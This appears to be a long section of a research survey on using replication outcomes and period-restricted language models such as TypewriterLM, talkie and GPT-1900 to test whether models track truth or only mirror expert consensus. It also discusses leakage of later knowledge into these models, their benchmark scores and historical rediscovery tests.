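Failed replications are a cleaner source of contrast questions than retractions because a replication tests the claim directly, by repeating the study with new data. They are also much more common. The New York Times (2026) describes a project of the early 2010s that repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result 39% of the time. In a later project on cancer biology, fewer than half of 50 experiments replicated successfully.

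The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to find out whether people and machines can judge the credibility of research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 164 papers published from 2009 to 2018. The researchers counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. By that measure, 49.3% of the papers replicated. For 40.4% the replication found no significant effect, and for 9.7% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

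A replication can fail even when the original claim is true. The new study may miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the old one in some way that matters. For example, researchers who repeat a 2009 study that showed Americans a picture of President Obama have to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. SCORE's ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% under 13 definitions. The highest figure comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which had already supported the claim.

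Many effects also shrank without disappearing. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. If a tester asks only whether one thing affects another, "yes" may still be the right answer even when the replication was classed as a failure. The tester could ask whether the effect is at least as large as a stated value, or keep only claims for which several large replications found an effect close to zero.

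### Forecasting replications

Another advantage of replications is that forecasters can predict the results before anyone knows them. A current model can be tested this way without the lookahead bias that spoils most questions about older science, because an unpublished outcome cannot be in its training data.

Researchers have long collected human forecasts of replication, often through prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. The price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) summarises four such projects with 103 replications, in which the markets picked the right outcome 73% of the time. SCORE collected forecasts from markets and structured group discussions. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares these forecasts with the results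 of 37 replications.

In 2025, the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated much of SCORE, launched a contest for automated forecasters. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Center for Open Science, 2025) explains that teams could use language models or any other automated method. Teams received each claim with its main statistics and estimated the probability that it would replicate. The Center scored the forecasts by squared error, so always answering 50% would score 0.25. In the first round, ten teams judged 132 claims whose outcomes were still secret, and none of them beat that baseline.

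The Center then released those outcomes for training. In the second round, all 15 teams beat 0.25 on 130 new claims. A preprint on the contest, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, also gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster rates a random claim that replicated above a random claim that did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Forecaster | Claims | AUC | Right outcome |
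| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier markets (Twardy) | 103 | not given | 73% |
| SCORE markets | 37 | 0.76 | 73% |
| SCORE group discussions | 37 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Automated, first round (median) | 132 | 0.53 | 51% |
| Automated, second round (median) | 130 | 0.66 | 63% |

People did better than the typical automated entry, but they judged different claims, and 37 is a small number. According to the preprint, the best second-round entries matched or beat earlier attempts at the same claims, depending on the comparison.

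Some of the improvement may have been specific to SCORE. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25 in the third round, which used 41 claims about health behaviour from a different project. The forecasts were still informative, since 61% of the highest-rated fifth of claims replicated, compared with 29% of the lowest-rated fifth. But the teams were overconfident about the claims they rated highly, perhaps because they had learned from earlier rounds in which more claims replicated.

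Predicting replications well may also require very little understanding. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) calculates replication probabilities with a formula called predictive power. On past replications, the formula had an average squared error of 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets. A model that applied a similar rule to the published statistics could match a crowd of experts without considering whether a claim made sense. The tester should therefore match claims by sample size and strength of the statistical result, or at least check whether the model does better than the formula.

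SCORE also included three automated systems that come close to being deliberate simulators of human belief. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) designed the systems to predict experts' assessments, as they describe in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*. The systems' scores roughly matched the spread of human judgments but couldn't separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. SCORE's human forecasters could do this to some extent, and a good simulator would have reproduced their successes as well as their mistakes, so the systems probably failed partly because they were poor simulators.

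Combining people with programs can help predict whether a finding will replicate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade in markets alongside programs trained on 402 earlier replications. The programs used 41 features of each paper, including its statistics, its authors and where it appeared. On 30 claims whose outcomes were not yet public, the mixed markets did at least as well as markets of programs alone in four of the six fields, but not in marketing or education. This suggests that people sometimes notice things those features don't capture, although five claims per field is very few.

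### Predicting people by imitating them

A language model can also play the participants in a study instead of judging the study. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tried this with 14 studies, of which nine had replicated with human participants and five had not. For each experimental setup, they collected 1,000 sets of answers from a model and ran the original statistical test on them. If the simulated participants showed the original effect, they counted this as a prediction that the study would replicate.

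The headline result was an F1 score of up to 77%, from the small model Mistral 7B on the 11 studies where its answers were usable. The reported figures imply that it predicted 8 of the 11 outcomes correctly. But 7 of those studies had replicated, so predicting success every time would have given 7 correct answers and an F1 score of 78%. The human replications were also published in 2018, so the models' training data may have included reports of them.

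*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. They had GPT-4 simulate the responses of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the predictions were at least as accurate as human forecasters'. The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, reports that many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain all of this accuracy.

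These models correctly inferred facts about people by simulating survey participants. This differs from imitating experts, because the simulated participants answer the survey rather than predict its results. The method is legitimate, but it works only for facts about how people respond. A model could do very well on these experiments and still repeat the experts' mistake about chromosomes. Replications in social science are therefore a weak guide to how a model would judge claims in physics or medicine.

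In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* found that leading models predicted the results of experiments about as accurately as human experts, but were poor at judging which of their predictions to trust. Models with similar accuracy to experts could make the same mistakes as the experts or entirely different ones, so a test of truth-tracking has to compare their answers claim by claim.

### Whether one finding is a consensus

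A single published finding usually isn't a period consensus. The researchers presumably believed it and a few reviewers approved it, but most experts in the field may never have read it, and those who did may have doubted it. Traders in the prediction markets picked the right outcome about 73% of the time, so they must have expected many of the findings to fail. A false claim that experts already doubt can't serve as a contrast question.

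The markets also provide a remedy, because their prices show what informed people believed on a particular date. The tester could keep only the claims that traders thought at least 80% likely to replicate. If the prices are accurate, up to a fifth of those claims will fail, and the failures are possible contrast questions. The tester also needs claims that the traders got right, which serve as controls just as surviving beliefs do.

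Probably no one could have foreseen most of those failures, though. If the best formulas and markets have errors of around 0.22, and constant guessing has an error of 0.25, the published papers may not contain enough information to predict which findings will fail. In that case, a low score would be weak evidence that a model doesn't track truth.

Whole lines of research make better test cases than single papers. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had just resisted a plate of chocolates gave up sooner on a difficult puzzle. Many other experiments seemed to show that self-control weakens with use, an effect called ego depletion. A 2010 review that pooled 198 tests found a fairly large effect, but in 2016 a joint replication by 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, found an effect close to zero. Some psychologists still defend a smaller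 effect, so the test question should be about the size found in 2010.

This claim had much broader support than a typical single finding, but there is good evidence that someone could have recognised that it was doubtful before the replication. In 2014 Evan Carter and Michael McCullough reanalysed the tests from the 2010 review and found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they found that the effect might be zero. A model trained only on text up to 2011 could have learned from many of the same studies without being able to copy Carter and McCullough's conclusion.

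## Training a model only on text from before the correction

Anyone who wants a model with no knowledge of events after 2011 has to train it from scratch on text from 2011 and earlier. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposed building such *period-restricted models*. A model trained on text up to 2019 could forecast the next five years, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately against what happened, while a model trained on text up to 1989 could try to reinvent the web.

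Evans expected two main obstacles. A leading model might need 50 trillion words of text, and training it might cost more than $200 million. He thought the shortage of text was less serious than it sounds, because most of the missing text is casual writing such as forum posts. Much of the best material, including scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias, goes back to 1900 or earlier. A language model could also paraphrase old documents to produce more training text. A current model might introduce modern facts, so Evans suggested training a weak 1900 model first and having it write the extra text for a stronger one.

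Training a modern model further on old books costs less than training one from scratch, but it leaves modern knowledge in place. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They sorted books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into five periods between 1750 and 1940, with about 10 million words from each. For each period, they trained a small model from scratch and retrained a modern one, Llama 3. They asked the models to complete sentences with words in senses that the Oxford English Dictionary dates to particular years. The retrained models wrote better English but often used senses from after their period. In one sentence, the retrained model for 1750–1820 ranked "pound" first, in a sense related to cars, while the model trained from scratch on the same books ranked it low.

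Small models have also become cheap to train. According to an estimate in Willison (2026), matching GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score over 22 tests, cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026 with the open software nanochat. The same software produced *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its training text stops just before Einstein published special relativity.

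### Which old text

Two larger models from 2026 were trained this way. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930.

TypewriterLM's corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Harvard Library's digitised books supply 97.7% of it. The rest includes British Library books, parliamentary debates and London criminal trials, while papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13%. This balance matters for contrast questions because books tend to report what experts have settled on, whereas measurements that conflict with the expert view are more likely to appear in journals. So the corpus may represent Cₜ, the period consensus, much better than Eₜ, the evidence that a truth-tracker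 would have to weigh.

talkie's 260 billion tokens come from a wider range of sources, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. That is still only about half of one percent of the amount Evans had in mind. Both collections are also mostly or entirely in English, so a 1913 model would probably have seen little of Wegener's first work on continental drift, which he published in German.

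Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because US copyright had expired on works up to then, and TypewriterLM's developers chose the last year before the First World War. Neither cutoff is tied to a scientific correction, so a tester who uses these models has to look for expert errors that fit the dates.

### How later text gets in

Old books often contain text added after publication, so TypewriterLM's developers removed library stamps, donors' notes, catalogue numbers and web addresses from theirs. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 had learned to write "Digitized by Google". A later editor's footnote correcting a mistaken belief does much more harm than a stray phrase like this, because it exposes the model to the correction it isn't supposed to have seen.

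Catalogues often list every volume of a journal or annual report under the year the series began, so whole volumes published after the cutoff can end up in the training data. TypewriterLM's developers asked the model when Czechoslovakia was founded, and it correctly answered 1918, five years after its cutoff. They traced the answer to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An early version of the model could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included later volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

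Misdated text is a particular problem for a test about science, because scientists publish in long-running journals. If the catalogue dates a journal by its first issue, a corpus meant to end in 1913 could include the article that overturned a belief forty years later. A tester should therefore check the date of every volume in a scientific series, even if they can't check the rest of the corpus.

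Levine and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise documents from after 1930 by their short runs of words, and used it to filter talkie's corpus. It might catch a document that mentions television sets or the United Nations, but it would be more likely to miss a footnote stating that human cells have 46 chromosomes, since all of those words were already in use by 1930.

The filter missed some later text. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed several of his laws. In one place, Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, and in another to the 13-billion version. They say the larger model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

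### Scanning errors and modern scanners

Text printed before 1931 has to be transcribed from paper, usually with optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns images of pages into text. Older OCR software makes many mistakes, especially on pages with complicated layouts. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, "Because" appears as "J)ecause" and parts of some lines are missing.

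Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of computing, the models trained on machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Correcting common errors with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

Modern AI transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts. For example, software trained on today's textbooks might replace a smudged number with the value we now accept. The team is building its own OCR system for old documents to avoid this.

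TypewriterLM was trained on existing transcriptions, filtered for quality. The filters kept Harvard books only if their OCR scores were above 92, dropped paragraphs shorter than 100 characters, and discarded fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols. These rules are sensible for teaching a model English, but they probably also remove many tables and formulas, which contain some of the evidence that a good reasoner would use against a mistaken consensus.

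### Vocabulary and pretraining

A tokenizer divides text into the pieces that a language model reads. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so "t" and "h" become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the". A tokenizer built from modern text would include pieces for modern words, so TypewriterLM's developers built one with 32,000 pieces from their own corpus. A modern tokenizer would probably be a minor source of leakage, because a model can't learn what "website" means if the word never appears in its training text.

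Pretraining then works as it does for any language model, except that there is less text. TypewriterLM was trained on about 140 billion tokens by going through its 54 billion tokens of text 2.59 times. The repetition may have reduced its ability to infer truths that nobody has stated, as it did in Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments. Evans's paraphrases might have the same drawback, because they would change the wording but repeat the facts.

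### Teaching the model to answer questions

The example answers used in post-training often come from a current model or from people alive today, and either source can reintroduce the later knowledge that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

Levine and colleagues first made question-and-answer pairs from old reference books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model, then judged talkie's responses to a range of requests, and they trained talkie towards the responses that the judge preferred. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

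The modern judge affected the style of talkie's answers. An earlier version came out of this stage writing in the numbered lists typical of today's chatbots. The judge may also have changed talkie's opinions, which is more worrying for contrast questions. Suppose talkie gives two answers about the origin of mountains, one of which mentions moving continents. Claude, which was trained on modern text, might favour that answer even when asked only how well each one follows the instructions. talkie would then be more likely to give the modern answer, even though it had never read a modern document. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a current model affects talkie's behaviour, and hope to use period models as judges in future.

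TypewriterLM's developers set a stricter rule. If p is a passage from before 1914, V(p) is the set of words in it and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", they accepted an answer only if

every word of the answer ∈ V(p) ∪ A

Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. A program rejected answers that broke the rule, with allowances for scanning errors and different forms of the same word. The developers kept 1,000 answers and had Claude Opus write a question for each. People then checked the questions for later knowledge. To get more pairs, the developers trained TypewriterLM to write questions for other answers, which produced 287,860 usable pairs.

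The rule is good at keeping out modern names and vocabulary but less effective against modern ideas, because "the continents have moved apart" uses only words that a geologist might have used in 1913. Current models also helped choose which pairs to keep. But the method doesn't seem to reduce the model's ability much. When another current model compared TypewriterLM's answers with those of GPT-1900, which was trained on answers that modern models wrote freely, it chose TypewriterLM's 46.5% of the time.

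A tester can avoid most of these problems by using the model as it was before post-training and comparing the probabilities it gives to two possible answers. This only requires the model to predict text, which it can already do.

### Checking for leaks

TypewriterLM's developers built a test called HISTORY-EVENT from Wikipedia's timelines, with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For each event, they measured how improbable the model found a short description of it together with the year. The measure is bits per byte:

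BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

NLL is the model's loss on the description, calculated as in pretraining. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes (roughly, characters) makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare. Before instruction training, TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.604 on descriptions of later ones. At these rates, an 80-character description would have a total loss of about 99 bits for an event before the cutoff and 128 bits for one after it.

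Levine and colleagues ran a similar check on talkie, using descriptions of nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times*. The probability the model assigned to the descriptions fell for events after 1930, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

These increases show that the cutoffs had a large effect, but they can't rule out leaks, because an average hardly changes if a model has read about a few later events. A model might also assign a low probability to a description because of an unfamiliar name or turn of phrase, whether or not it could have predicted the event.

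In a second check on HISTORY-EVENT, the model has to explain each event and give its year. The developers removed descriptions that contained a year, and then events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a current model, couldn't explain and date correctly. That left 1,744 questions. Gemini also marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the correct extra information.

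| Model after instruction training | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events recalled, strict | Later events recalled, relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (larger instruction set) | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

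The low figures for later events are reassuring only if the model can recall what it has read. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage, but it recalled almost nothing from its own period either. We can roughly correct for poor recall. TypewriterLM recalled about 7 of 1,168 later events by the relaxed standard. If it recalls a fifth of the events it has read about, its corpus may cover about 35 of those later events. For talkie, which recalled 9, the same calculation gives about 17. These estimates are crude because some answers may be lucky guesses, and leaked events probably appear less often in the corpus and are harder to recall.

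A strict standard misses some leaks because the model gets the details wrong. For example, talkie's answer about Roosevelt got several dates wrong, including placing the Emergency Banking Act in 1935 instead of 1933. Knowledge of later events also doesn't show up in every answer. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked whether there would be a second world war, replied that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", even though the developers had found that it had picked up some details of that war.

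Because none of these checks covers science, a model could pass them all even if its training data included the paper that corrected an old belief. The tester therefore also needs to ask about scientific discoveries made after the cutoff. Searching the corpus for the terms in each contrast question would also help, and this is possible for TypewriterLM because its developers released the text.

### The cost in ability

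Restricting a model to old text makes it less capable. TypewriterLM's developers compared several models trained on old text with two modern ones on multiple-choice tests. ARC has an easy set and a harder set of school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the ending that best fits an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model before instruction training | Text up to | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
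| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Scores rise with the cutoff year among the period models, but the later models are also larger, so the table can't show how much the date matters. Compared with modern models, talkie does poorly for its size. It is about eight times the size of GPT-2 XL but does only about as well on HellaSwag, and Qwen3-4B does far better than talkie on all three tests at less than a third of its size.

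Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computing, to separate the effect of the text from the effects of size and design. The twin did better on average. About half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have been expected to answer. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the different range of subjects in old text explain much of the remaining gap.

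Writing style also accounts for some of the apparent gap. TypewriterLM's developers selected HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite them in 1800s prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. talkie scored 52.3% on the rewritten questions, nearly matching Qwen3-4B. Testers should therefore word contrast questions as someone in the period would have, or a period model may fail because the English is unfamiliar.

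Period models can even do better than modern ones at representing the period they were trained on. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 and compared the probabilities that models gave to answers from the period and to alternatives that were wrong or too modern in style. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie preferred the period answer 44.0% of the time, against 34.1% for its modern twin and 38.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. Talkie's score fell to 25.1% after instruction training, which is another reason to test the model before that stage. The period models did much worse than commercial ones when they had to write their own answers.

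These scores are no evidence that talkie tracks truth, because the answer key consists of what people wrote at the time.

The main concern with contrast questions is that a period model may not reason well enough to disagree with the experts for good reasons. TypewriterLM scores only 27.9% on the harder school science questions. Some of those questions depend on discoveries made after 1913, but a model this close to guessing probably can't weigh a decade of conflicting measurements. We therefore learn very little if it repeats the period's mistake.

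There is some evidence that period models can go beyond what they have read. Levine and colleagues gave talkie examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. Shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the function that decodes it, by changing a plus sign to a minus. All of its correct programs were this simple, and similar models did better as they got larger.

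In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a much more capable model, comparable to GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. The GPT-3-level model had apparently not been released by mid-September. They had not updated their announcement, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper from that month, still described the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest models of its kind.

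### Yearly series and the missing decades

Finance researchers have built series of period-restricted models to test share-price predictions without lookahead bias. *DatedGPT* consists of twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, and its instruction training used only documents from its own year. The models perform about as well as other open models of their size, which suggests that a cutoff reduces performance only slightly when there is plenty of clean text from before it.

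Researchers disagree about whether a model can be limited to earlier text without losing any performance. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, claims that its models stay within their cutoffs without performing worse. But much of the evidence comes from predicting share returns, where a second model turns the language model's output into a forecast and can make up for some of its weaknesses. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, which describes chat versions of ChronoGPT, acknowledges that the cutoffs limit performance.

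A yearly series of models could show when the answer to a contrast question changes. A human-belief simulator should abandon an overturned belief at about the time experts do, while a truth-tracker should abandon it once the evidence favours the correction, which may be years earlier. Evans suggested a way to make such a series with less computation. Developers could train a model on text up to 2021, save a copy as the 2021 model, and continue training the original on text from 2022 onwards.

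For older science, the closest thing to a yearly series is Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens. Researchers could test the later models on continental drift. Another family, trained on American newspapers, has cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, but its models have only 110 million parameters each, and newspapers contain little of the detailed evidence needed to answer scientific questions.

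The finance series start around 1999, leaving a long gap that includes the stomach ulcer question. NoLBERT's text ends in 1995, which is too late for this question because antibiotics had already been officially recommended. Training a capable model with a 1985 cutoff would require journals and textbooks that are mostly still in copyright.

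## What models trained on old text say where their period was wrong

Most of the larger period-restricted models are trained on text that ends between 1900 and the 1940s, when physicists gave up several of their firmest beliefs. In the 2026 project Machina Mirabilis, the developer Michael Hla asked whether a model trained only on old text could work out parts of modern physics. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens. Its evaluation is probably the closest anyone has come to asking a period model contrast questions.

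### Four puzzles for a classical physicist

Hla asked about four subjects on which the physicists of 1900 were mistaken. Each question described some observations, stated the classical assumptions and asked the model to make sense of them. The history behind the four subjects is roughly this:

| Subject | What most physicists believed in 1900 | What didn't fit | The later answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
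| Black-body radiation (the glow of hot objects) | Matter can give off energy in any amount, however small | Hot objects give off too little light of short wavelength | Matter and light exchange energy in fixed amounts |
| Photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal) | Light is a continuous wave | Brighter light frees more electrons, but only bluer light frees faster ones | Light delivers its energy in fixed amounts |
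| Relativity | Light travels through the ether, and so does the Earth | Experiments fail to detect the Earth's motion through the ether | Light has the same speed for every observer |
| Gravity | Gravity is a force that acts instantly across space | Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's law predicts | Gravity is the curvature of space and time |

Before questioning GPT-1900, Hla trained it further on physics books of the period and then on example conversations. In the last stage, the model answered physics puzzles, a current language model scored the answers, and training made the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which describes one version, the model had to work out why nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain the observations.

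GPT-1900 occasionally answered that light comes in discrete amounts, which Einstein proposed in 1905. Hla considers the model too small to reason properly and treats its better answers as only hints of physical intuition.

The prompt may have supplied most of the idea. If a question states that energy flows continuously and then describes results that don't fit, a model can get the right answer without using any physics, by replacing "continuous" with its opposite, "discrete".

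GPT-1900's judge, like talkie's, could draw on modern science. Suppose one answer in a thousand mentions discrete light at first, and each round of training doubles the odds of such answers because the judge scores them higher. After ten rounds, about half the answers mention it. The model had to produce the idea first, but the judge's scoring made it common. A model can also learn phrases that score well with no argument behind them. And because training rewarded explanations of why classical physics fails, GPT-1900 may have learned to give that failure as the explanation for everything.

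Radioactivity would be a good test of whether a model has only learned to reject classical physics. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps giving off heat with no visible source, which seemed to contradict the conservation of energy. Energy is conserved, but the belief that atoms can't change into other atoms was wrong. A model that had only learned to reject classical physics would give up both beliefs.

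Hla didn't systematically score the answers on the four subjects, so it is hard to tell how often the good answers occur. The description of version 6 gives an overall physics score of 0.58, but it doesn't give the scale or a score from before the last stage of training. Hla took that version from the point where its score peaked, and he names version 11 as the best. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes a model look better than it is. If ten equally good versions had random errors in their scores, the highest score would on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error.

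Old books could have supplied the idea too. Newton thought light was a stream of small particles, and nineteenth-century authors often described his theory before rejecting it, so an answer that light consists of particles may only repeat Newton. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that energy is exchanged in fixed amounts, and some versions of GPT-1900 could have been trained on text about his proposal. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the version underlying the physics models, lists extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Another of Hla's descriptions, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard model's training data includes some text from after 1900. He also built a version whose physics training used only earlier text, and good answers from that one would be better evidence.

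### What the model found likely before anyone judged it

Hla also compared the probabilities that the model gave to classical and modern ideas. One can express such a comparison as log-odds:

L = ln [p(classical statement) / p(modern statement)]

L is 0 if the model assigns the two statements equal probability, and about 1.1 if it assigns the classical one three times the probability of the other. GPT-1900 favoured the classical ideas, and did so more strongly after the extra training on period physics books.

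This result is more direct evidence about truth and consensus than the model's striking later answers about discrete light, because Hla measured it before a modern judge had influenced the model. It suggests that GPT-1900's initial answers matched the views of physicists of its time. The later answers are therefore unlikely to reflect something the model had already inferred from the old evidence, and the prompts and rewards explain them better.

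GPT-1900 answered more like a physicist the more physicists it read. A human-belief simulator should do this, but a truth-tracker might well do it too, because physics books contain evidence as well as opinion. By 1899 there was a great deal of evidence that light is a wave and very little that it is anything else, so B(E₁₈₉₉), the answer that the evidence of 1899 best supported, was probably the same as the consensus. Some of the shift may not reflect belief at all, since a model trained on more physics books will assign higher probability to their usual phrases.

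Adding the awkward observations makes the comparison more useful, because a model that tracks truth then has to weigh evidence that wasn't available when its books were written. A tester could measure L for the same two statements with and without the observations. Suppose L is 2.0 with no observations, 0.5 after a description of the photoelectric effect, and 2.0 after an equally long description of an experiment with mirrors. The model would still favour the classical statement, but it would have responded to the evidence. A good simulation of the period's physicists should keep L high, because most of those who knew about the photoelectric effect kept the wave theory until the 1920s.

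Some of the four subjects are fairer tests than others, and the ether is one of the less fair ones because experiments never quite refuted it. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley made the most famous attempt to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and found nothing. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that many physicists, including Michelson, concluded that the ether's effects must be hidden. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to cancel the expected signal.

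*Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) points out that Lorentz's theory and Einstein's special relativity make the same predictions for every possible experiment. They differ only on whether an undetectable state of absolute rest exists. Physicists preferred Einstein's version because it was simpler and explained more. A model that affirms the ether may therefore be weighing simplicity differently from Einstein, so its answer is weak evidence that it imitates experts. A better question is whether a fast-moving clock runs slow, because both theories imply that it does and most physicists of 1900 would have denied it.

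*GPT-1905*, Hla's sister model, was trained on about 40 billion tokens and might suit that question. However, it learned some of Lorentz's theory of electrons, so it could copy part of the answer.

### Rediscovering a theory

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious test in early 2026. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), an AI system would receive all knowledge from before 1911 and have to produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, by itself. He offered this as a test of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

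The 1911 cutoff makes the general relativity test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had published the theory's central idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907. A model trained on German physics journals up to 1911 could copy that idea, but would still have to find the mathematics, which took Einstein until November 1915.

The computer scientist David Harel and his colleagues devised a general procedure called the Einstein Test. Developers first submit the design of their system. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that came before it. The system can request experimental results, which a team of experts supplies if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. To pass, the system must reach a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

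Because the committee chooses the breakthrough late, developers can't tune a system to one discovery. Access to experiments makes this a fairer test of scientific ability, but the result depends less on old text, because a system that can obtain the decisive measurement no longer has to weigh the ambiguous evidence that misled the experts. Harel and colleagues also warn that the opening instructions could reveal too much by stressing facts whose importance became clear only later. GPT-1900's prompts probably did this, and it is hard to avoid in any question about a known discovery.

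The pass mark could also be hard to apply. A system that arrived at Lorentz's theory would match every prediction of special relativity while keeping the ether, and the committee would have to decide whether that counts as a pass.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative to historical tests. It adds that if AI systems rediscovered old theories but found no new ones, this might be because the laws still unknown are too complicated or too hard to test.

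*Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a very small world of this kind. The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on arithmetic in which zero never appeared, then gave them problems that required it. The models had difficulty with these problems, but earlier training on language helped. The tester controls exactly what the arithmetic examples reveal, but the examples express no false beliefs. To produce a contrast question, the tester would have to add text by writers who misread the evidence.

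### Whether the data of 1911 pointed to Einstein

The Hassabis test can distinguish a truth-tracker from a simulator only if somebody could have inferred general relativity from what was known in 1911. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that nobody could have inferred it from the data. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to being pushed, as Newton's theory assumes. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and it might have added a planet rather than rebuilt the theory of space and time.

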